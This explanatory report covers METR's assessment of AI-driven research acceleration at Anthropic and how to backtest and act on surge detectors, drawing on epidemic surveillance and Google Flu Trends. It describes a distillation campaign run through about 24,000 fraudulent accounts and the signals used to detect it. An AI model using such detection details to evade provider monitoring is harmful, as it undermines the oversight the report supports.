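METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out a week later. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It also examined test scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI agents. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

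METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

The extra data came largely from models the public had never seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed the difference between its figure and the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card to these newer models. thezvi thought that, with public models alone, someone could still argue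 that capability had jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise grown at the old rate.

The published numbers allow a rough check of that argument. If the old trend was 13.6 points a year, a single jump of 5.8 points with no other change would give a gain of 19.4 points in the year from October 2025. That is 1.4 times the old rate, just below METR's interval. Growth at 1.9 times the old rate would instead put the index 6.1 points above the old trend after six months, close to where Mythos Preview was in April, and 12.2 points above it after a year. The ratio of 1.86 from April's earliest break was very near METR's eventual estimate, but at the time the score fitted a single jump equally well.

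Bot Mutiny reports that METR got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable choices of data and method, so a single jump remains possible. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

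Adding unreleased models to a public series also creates a dating problem. Dating older models by their release and the newest by the end of training makes the recent period look shorter than it was. If release normally follows training by two months, a year's gain appears to take ten months and growth looks 20% faster. Dating every model by the end of training avoids this.

METR listed further reasons why its estimate might be wrong. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI may be improving unusually fast. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary growth afterwards look like an acceleration. The estimate might also be too low, because some growth rates had risen again recently and the index had sometimes understated gains in real-world impact. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller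 voran*, uncutnews' German reprint of METR's text, members of the team disagreed after seeing the internal evidence, though most accepted the twofold estimate.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted so long. METR also thought that AI's share had grown over time and that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. This is compatible with Anthropic's claim in April that human research explained the gains up to Mythos Preview.

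Researchers told METR that AI mostly sped up their work by assisting them. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though there were signs that it might soon. In informal Slack polls in October, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, about double the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into them and individual productivity gains differ from gains for the whole company. If the answers were accurate, raising the 12-fold gain to the power of 0.19 would give a 1.6-fold speed-up.

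Readers can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, but METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and published a version without, among other things, the estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgment more than is ideal. Bot Mutiny also reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capability and safety work.

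Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what drove the speed-up would have harmed the company commercially and shown competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a reasonable reason to withhold research methods, but a less convincing one to withhold a summary figure such as AI's share at each stage of training, which would help readers judge the 80% without telling a competitor how to achieve it.

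### Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold

The answer matters because, Rodriguez reports, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its AI development by the time AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one.

Alongside its assessment, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the company's August report. The review agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR also wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation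 as her colleagues' work, read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already.

McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say by how much. He did not concede that the company had crossed the threshold. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed and of where it stood under its policy.

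Part of the disagreement comes from treating a doubling of growth as a doubling caused by AI. Suppose growth is 1.9 times its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, growth would be 1.18 times the old rate, so AI multiplies growth by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. The table repeats this calculation for the ends of METR's interval and for other shares.

| Growth compared with the old rate | AI causes 50% of the increase | 80% | 100% |
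|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 2.8 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

On the central estimates, AI had not doubled the pace by October, and it had probably contributed less in July. But the old rate already reflects some AI use, since Anthropic's researchers were using AI models before October 2025. Benzinga describes the company's August claim as a comparison with no AI at all, and on that basis the multiplier would be higher than the table shows. The public figures therefore support METR's description of the claim as "plausible" better than a firm conclusion that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR saw more than it could publish, so its opinion deserves some weight beyond those figures.

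The April wording also gave doubling only as an example, and Anthropic intended the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop. Requiring proof of a full doubling would work against that purpose, because the proof takes most of a year to collect.

### Where thirteen months went

METR dates the change to October 2025. The first signal came 188 days (about six months) after October 1, and outside confirmation came 400 days (about thirteen months) after that same date.

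| Period | Days | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 to 24 February 2026 | 146 | No model stood clearly above the old trend |
| 24 February to 7 April | 42 | Anthropic used and tested Mythos Preview before publishing |
| 7 April to 12 August | 127 | Anthropic published further readings, and METR's access had not begun |
| 12 August to 29 October | 78 | METR examined the data |
| 29 October to 5 November | 7 | METR's work at the company had ended, and publication followed |

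The date when growth changed is uncertain. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.7, it still counted Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, as part of the old trend. If growth changed only with Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported the change six weeks after its staff began using the model. The six-month figure assumes that growth changed in October, a date analysts could identify only after later models had arrived.

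Arranging outside access also took time. McCandlish said Anthropic had started the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. But an earlier start would not necessarily have brought an earlier answer. If METR had begun its 78 days of work on the day of the first signal, it would have finished on 24 June, before Anthropic had completed any of the three unreleased models that strengthened the case. METR's work ended about eight months after the first internal use of Mythos Preview, which is about how long it took to distinguish faster growth from a single jump in the earlier hypothetical example, with a new best model every two months.

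Outsiders could have shortened their wait only by seeing scores for unreleased models sooner. Anthropic could have published an index score for each model when the model finished training, without naming it or explaining how it had improved. The three unreleased models would then have added points to the public trend from July, while METR was still collecting its evidence.

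## Testing a warning system and acting on its alerts

Before relying on a detector, an operator can estimate its delay and false-alarm rate with a backtest, which runs the detector on past data. The operator goes through the data one day at a time, gives the detector the data as they stood that evening, and records any alert. Past data rarely contain enough surges to measure the delay, so the operator also adds simulated ones.

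### Storing the data as they stood

*An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes a database built for this purpose. For every value, it stores the date the events happened and the date the database issued the figure. It adds each revised count as a new entry and keeps the old one, so an analyst can recover what the database contained on any past date.

In a hypothetical case, confirmed abusive requests jump from 100 a day to 150 on a Monday, and reports arrive with the delays used earlier (40% on the same day, then 30%, 20% and 10%). The recorded total for Monday is 60 that evening, 105 on Tuesday, 135 on Wednesday and 150 on Thursday. With an alert threshold of 130, the alert comes on Wednesday. A backtest on the final data would use 150 as Monday evening's count, so the detector would appear to have no delay.

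Revised data distorted a prominent evaluation in 2026. Google researchers had built an AI system that writes forecasting software, and reported that the software's forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions had an 11% lower error score than the CDC's combined forecast. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, found that the Google forecasts had used revised data, while the CDC's forecasters had worked with the figures available each week. Bracher and Funk grouped the forecasts by how much the latest count was later revised.

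| Later revision of the latest count | Share of forecasts | Google's reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 0% |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 8% |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 5% |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 10% |
| Over 25% | 18% | 31% |

Weeks with large revisions may also be harder to forecast for other reasons. But a better method should have shown some gain where the data hardly changed, and this one showed none. The system may still be good, since a revised version made forecasts in real time the following season and ranked first for all three diseases it covered.

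Revised data can also lead an operator to choose the wrong signal. In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) predicted which of 306 American hospital regions would see weekly cases rise by at least 25%. Testing with final data made some results look up to 10% better. Two indicators based on insurance claims forecast case numbers equally well with final data, but one was clearly better with the data available at the time, because later claims changed it less.

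*Forecasting* (2020) describes a subtler error, fitting a model mainly to revised figures and then running it on unrevised ones. This happens when an analyst fits the model to the whole series, because the older values in a database have mostly been revised and the newest have not. For a detector that tests same-day counts, the remedy is to set the threshold from earlier same-day counts.

An operator that has kept no old versions can start now and run the new detector silently alongside the existing one for a few months. Bracher and Funk consider such live tests the best way to compare forecasts.

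### Adding surges of known size

An artificial surge has a known start date and size, so the analyst can measure exactly how long the system takes to detect it. Noufaily and colleagues simulated outbreaks with totals of about 2, 3, 5 or 10 times the daily standard deviation, spread over roughly three weeks and following the same weekly pattern as ordinary cases. Their largest outbreaks added an average of half a standard deviation a day, so an operator concerned about larger surges should expect higher detection rates than they found.

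For a growing service, multiplying the real counts is better than adding a fixed number to them. Multiplying by 1.2 from a random date onwards creates a lasting 20% rise that keeps the weekday pattern and most of the irregular variation. Multiplying the first day's count by 1.01, the second by 1.01², and so on adds growth of 1% a day.

Another option is to copy a real surge. *A Bayesian System to Detect and Track Outbreaks of Influenza-Like Illnesses* added 2,787 patients with breathing problems from September 2014 to the records for March 2015, when flu and other viruses were already common. The detector signalled on the second day, after 152 of the extra patients had arrived. It gave no signal in March without them. One copied outbreak is too few to estimate a detection rate, but its shape is realistic because it comes from real data. *Ensemble-labeling of infectious disease time series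 to evaluate early warning systems* notes that artificial events are an accepted substitute only where the pattern of real ones is well understood. AI services have few well-recorded surges, so an operator should test artificial surges of several shapes.

The number of trials limits what a backtest can establish. If a detector catches 80 of 100 simulated surges, the 95% range for its true detection rate is about 72% to 88%. False alarms are harder to measure because they need long stretches of quiet data. A year without a false alarm is still compatible with a true rate of three a year.

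### Plotting delay against false alarms

Each threshold gives one false-alarm rate and one average delay. The analyst can draw a curve for each detector by repeating the backtest with many thresholds. The table gives points on two such curves for the service in the earlier example, with an average of 100 events a day, a variance of 400 and a rise in the average to 120. The figures come from standard approximations.

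| Average time between false alarms | Delay, single-day threshold | Delay, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5 days | 4 days |
| 100 days | 11 days | 6 days |
| 1 year | 27 days | 8 days |
| 10 years | 142 days | 13 days |

An operator that accepts a false alarm every month has little reason to prefer CUSUM, but one that tolerates a false alarm only every ten years would wait more than four months longer to detect a surge with the simple threshold than with CUSUM.

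Published evaluations often give only one point per detector. In *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017) ran 21 methods, mostly with their recommended or default settings, on 231,000 simulated weekly series. The table shows six of the methods, with false-alarm rates converted to weeks per year.

| Method | False-alarm weeks a year | Outbreaks detected | Detected in the first week | Alert weeks that were real |
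|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial regression | 0.4 | 45% | 36% | 68% |
| Improved Farrington | 0.5 | 43% | 34% | 58% |
| Poisson regression | 1.7 | 68% | 57% | 42% |
| C1 | 3.6 | 66% | 57% | 21% |
| Bayes 3 | 5.8 | 83% | 72% | 24% |
| CUSUM | 23 | 81% | 71% | 10% |

Poisson regression detected about as many outbreaks as C1 with half the false alarms, so it was the better choice on these data. But the table isn't enough to rank the improved Farrington method against Bayes 3, which detected nearly twice as many outbreaks but raised eleven times as many false alarms. CUSUM's poor result is weak evidence against the method, because a higher threshold would have given it far fewer false alarms.

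The last column applies to simulated data in which 6.2% of weeks had outbreaks. If only 1% of weeks had outbreaks, the improved Farrington method's share would fall from 58% to about 17%.

Warning systems that detect similar shares of surges can differ in how quickly they detect them. In *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model*, most of the detectors caught similar shares of outbreaks at a false-alarm rate of about 5%, but one took several days longer than two of the others.

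Average delay depends on how the analyst scores misses, as it did in Itkin's study of hallucinations. *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025) uses a 60-day delay for each miss. Under that rule, a detector that catches eight of ten surges after five days each has an average delay of 16 days.

The analyst also has to decide in advance which alerts count as true, because otherwise they could match almost any alert to some later rise. In *DESA* (2025), a software package that detects epidemics from school absences, an alert is true only if it comes within the 14 days before the epidemic's reference date. An alert 20 days before that date counts as false, although it might have been an early sign.

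### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used web searches to estimate the percentage of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness, up to two weeks before the CDC published its figures. *Google Disease Trends*, by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, explains that the system began with about 50 million search terms and kept a small set that best matched past CDC figures. Before the 2012–13 season, the system's largest error in a national estimate was 1.13 percentage points. For the week starting 13 January 2013, it estimated 10.56%, while the CDC's figure was 4.52%.

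Copeland and colleagues blamed news coverage, which they thought had led worried people to search for flu. The system already had a detector that removed sudden spikes in searches, because spikes caused by news usually lasted three to seven days. In 2012–13 the extra searches continued all season, and the detector did not remove them.

Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, doubted this explanation. The estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, a period that includes the season before the heavy coverage. The system had also performed relatively well during earlier media panics over bird flu and swine flu. The researchers suspected that changes to Google's search engine were partly responsible for the overestimates. A search engine that suggests more flu-related searches will record more of them even if no more people are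 ill.

Whatever the cause, Google could have noticed the problem before 2013 by running a CUSUM on the system's errors, because the CDC's figures arrived soon after each estimate. A CUSUM adds up successive errors, so it grows quickly when nearly all of them have the same sign.

Google tested several remedies on the 2012–13 data. Retraining the model on data up to 2012 would have lowered the January estimate from 10.56% to 8.21%, and a regression that limits the influence of individual search terms would have lowered it to 5.82%. Google adopted a version of that regression and added a correction for news coverage. In the next season, the estimates were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and their peak was about 30% above the CDC's.

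Outside researchers got better results by correcting the estimates with the CDC's own recent figures:

- Martin, Xu and Yasui (2014), in *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, rescaled the estimates using the relationship between weekly changes in the two series. Of 29 weeks with high flu activity, 17 were then within 10% of the CDC's figure, compared with two originally.
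- *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* refitted the relationship continually. Adding the search data reduced the average error by 16% to 53% compared with using past flu levels alone.
- Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, used CDC data as they stood each week. Their correction reduced the mean squared error by 44% in ordinary seasons and by 89% in 2012–13.

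Kandula and Shaman conclude that critics judged the system against the wrong goal, since its developers intended it to supplement official data. Their results support using it as a supplement in ordinary seasons, when the corrected estimates had a mean squared error of 0.215, compared with 0.301 for forecasts from CDC data alone. In 2012–13, though, the correction prevented a much larger error, but adding search data still made the estimates worse, with an error of 0.617 compared with 0.431 for CDC data alone.

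An outsider who estimates AI use from searches or app downloads could make the same kind of correction whenever a company publishes its actual usage. The correction would be weaker because these figures come months apart, and a bias could grow between them.

Poor record-keeping made the failure harder to study. Lazer and colleagues found that a file labelled as results from the 2009 model contained those of the 2008 model. They could confirm this only because the Internet Archive had kept an old copy of Google's page.

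### Checking an alert

After an alert, staff have to find out what raised the count. It makes sense to begin with quick checks and with checks for faults that would invalidate every later check.

| Order | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data fault | Compare the count with a separately recorded one, such as billing; look for duplicates, gaps and late batches |
| 2 | Changed definition | Read the record of changes to the counting system; recalculate recent weeks under the old definition |
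| 3 | One customer or automated traffic | Remove the largest accounts; look for accounts that act together |
| 4 | Product launch | Check dates of releases, price changes and promotions; add the old and new models together |
| 5 | One-off jump | See whether the count levels off at the new height |
| 6 | Lasting change in growth | See whether the count keeps moving away from the old trend |

Data faults can look like surges. McDonald and colleagues show a spike in reported COVID-19 cases around Charlotte, North Carolina. A correction on 19 October 2020 removed the spike and changed the earlier figures. Such spikes can occur when an agency clears a backlog or changes its definition of a case.

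Changing a definition can also make the old threshold unsuitable. *Individual and population level uncertainty interact*, a simulation study of outbreak surveillance, finds that switching diagnostic tests without adjusting the action thresholds may worsen detection. An operator that changes how it classifies abusive requests should therefore set a new baseline, even if the change caused no alert.

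The third check has to cover groups of coordinated accounts as well as large individual accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said the companies were using the answers to train their own models. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so removing the largest few would probably have changed the total very little. In traffic it attributed to DeepSeek, Anthropic found identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts. It linked the activity to the three companies through network addresses and request metadata.

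The largest campaign involved more than 13 million exchanges, which Anthropic attributed to MiniMax. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model of its own, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic published neither the campaign's start date nor the date it detected the campaign, so the detection delay is unknown.

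The first four checks may take hours, but distinguishing a one-off jump from faster growth takes more data. Suppose daily requests normally vary by 10%, and they jump by 20% and then grow 1 percentage point a day faster than before. It would take about 17 days for the estimated extra growth to be two standard errors above zero. Staff who need to act sooner have to estimate how likely each explanation is.

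### Updating the probability from a second signal

In the earlier example with 200 series, 13% of alerts were real. A second signal can change that probability without the operator having to make it a condition for raising an alert. The calculation uses odds, the probability that a surge is real divided by the probability that it isn't:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the signal in a real surge / chance of the signal in a false alarm).

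The odds of a real surge before spending is checked are 0.13/0.87, or about 0.15. Suppose spending is unusually high in 80% of real surges and 8% of false alarms. High spending is then ten times as likely in a real surge, so it raises the odds to 1.5, a probability of about 60%. Normal spending occurs in 20% of real surges and 92% of false alarms, so it lowers the probability from 13% to about 3%.

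The tenfold ratio applies only if the two signals have different sources of error, and request and token counts from the same logs often share them. Suppose half of the false alarms come from automated traffic or double counting, which raise both counts. Token use is then high in all of those false alarms and in 8% of the others, or 54% overall. The ratio drops from 10 to about 1.5, and high token use raises the probability that the alert is real only from 13% to 18%. Spending data can have the same problem if the billing system takes its figures from the request logs.

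An operator can estimate the ratio from its past alerts by recording the second signal and what staff eventually found each time. Only about two real surges occur each year, and simulated surges can't make up for the shortage of examples unless the analyst knows how a surge affects both signals.

Studies of disease outbreaks suggest that combining signals helps most when none of them is good alone. Lyu and colleagues tried to detect 488 rises in COVID-19 across 152 American hospital regions from 12 data streams, with a false-positive rate of 5%. With three weeks of data, the best streams, such as hospital admissions, detected 80% to 95% of the rises within two weeks. Compared with the best single stream in each group, combining streams improved detection by an average of 2% for strong streams, 21% for medium ones and 50% for weak ones. The results overstate how well the strong streams perform,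 because Lyu and colleagues used those same streams to decide afterwards when each rise had occurred.

McDonald and colleagues got a less encouraging result, with their extra indicators improving forecasts mainly when cases were flat or falling. Only searches about loss of smell or taste helped, on average, when cases were rising. A backtest of combined signals should report its results for surges separately, because most of the apparent improvement can come from other periods.

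### Matching the response to the cost

An alert is worth investigating if the investigation costs less than the probability of a real surge multiplied by the loss that investigating would prevent. If the probability is 13%, the loss prevented has to be more than about eight times the cost of the investigation (1/0.13). At 60% it has to be more than 1.7 times the cost, and at 3% more than 30 times. If investigating would prevent only half of the loss from a surge, perhaps because the alert comes late, the total loss has to be twice as large as these multiples.

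The same calculation applies to every later step. In a hypothetical case, an unnoticed surge would cost an operator $40,000 in failed requests during its first week. Renting extra servers for that week to prevent those failures would cost $10,000, so an investigation that finds a real surge would save $30,000.

| Action | Cost | Saving if the surge is real | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate for a few hours | $2,000 | $30,000 | 7% |
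| Rent extra servers for a week | $10,000 | $40,000 | 25% |
| Sign a one-year contract for servers | $400,000 | $500,000 | 80% |

The first alert, with a probability of 13%, justifies only an investigation. If spending is also high, the probability rises to 60%, which justifies renting servers while staff continue their checks. The operator should not sign the contract until staff have ruled out a launch or a one-off jump. Over a year, the operator in the earlier example would spend $28,000 investigating about 14 alerts and save about $54,000.

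Temporary measures suit early alerts because the operator can undo them if the alert turns out to be false. OpenAI and Moonshot used temporary limits or pauses in sign-ups during the surges described earlier. A pause in sign-ups turns away genuine customers and hides demand, so limiting the heaviest users may be a better first step.

The calculation needs different figures for warnings about capability. Rerunning a test or adding harder tasks takes so little effort that it is worth doing after almost any alert. Stronger safeguards are more burdensome, but the harm they prevent may be large and permanent. If missing a real warning would do a thousand times as much harm as taking a precaution, the precaution is worthwhile when the alert has more than a 0.1% chance of being right. Waiting for confirmation can then do more harm than acting early, especially with a measure such as Anthropic's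 twofold threshold, which takes most of a year to test. But nobody can estimate such losses well, and a large enough guess would justify any precaution.

It is easier to judge whether an action can be reversed than how large a loss will be. A developer can end a two-week release delay as soon as the checks are complete, but can't recall a model's weights after other people have downloaded them.
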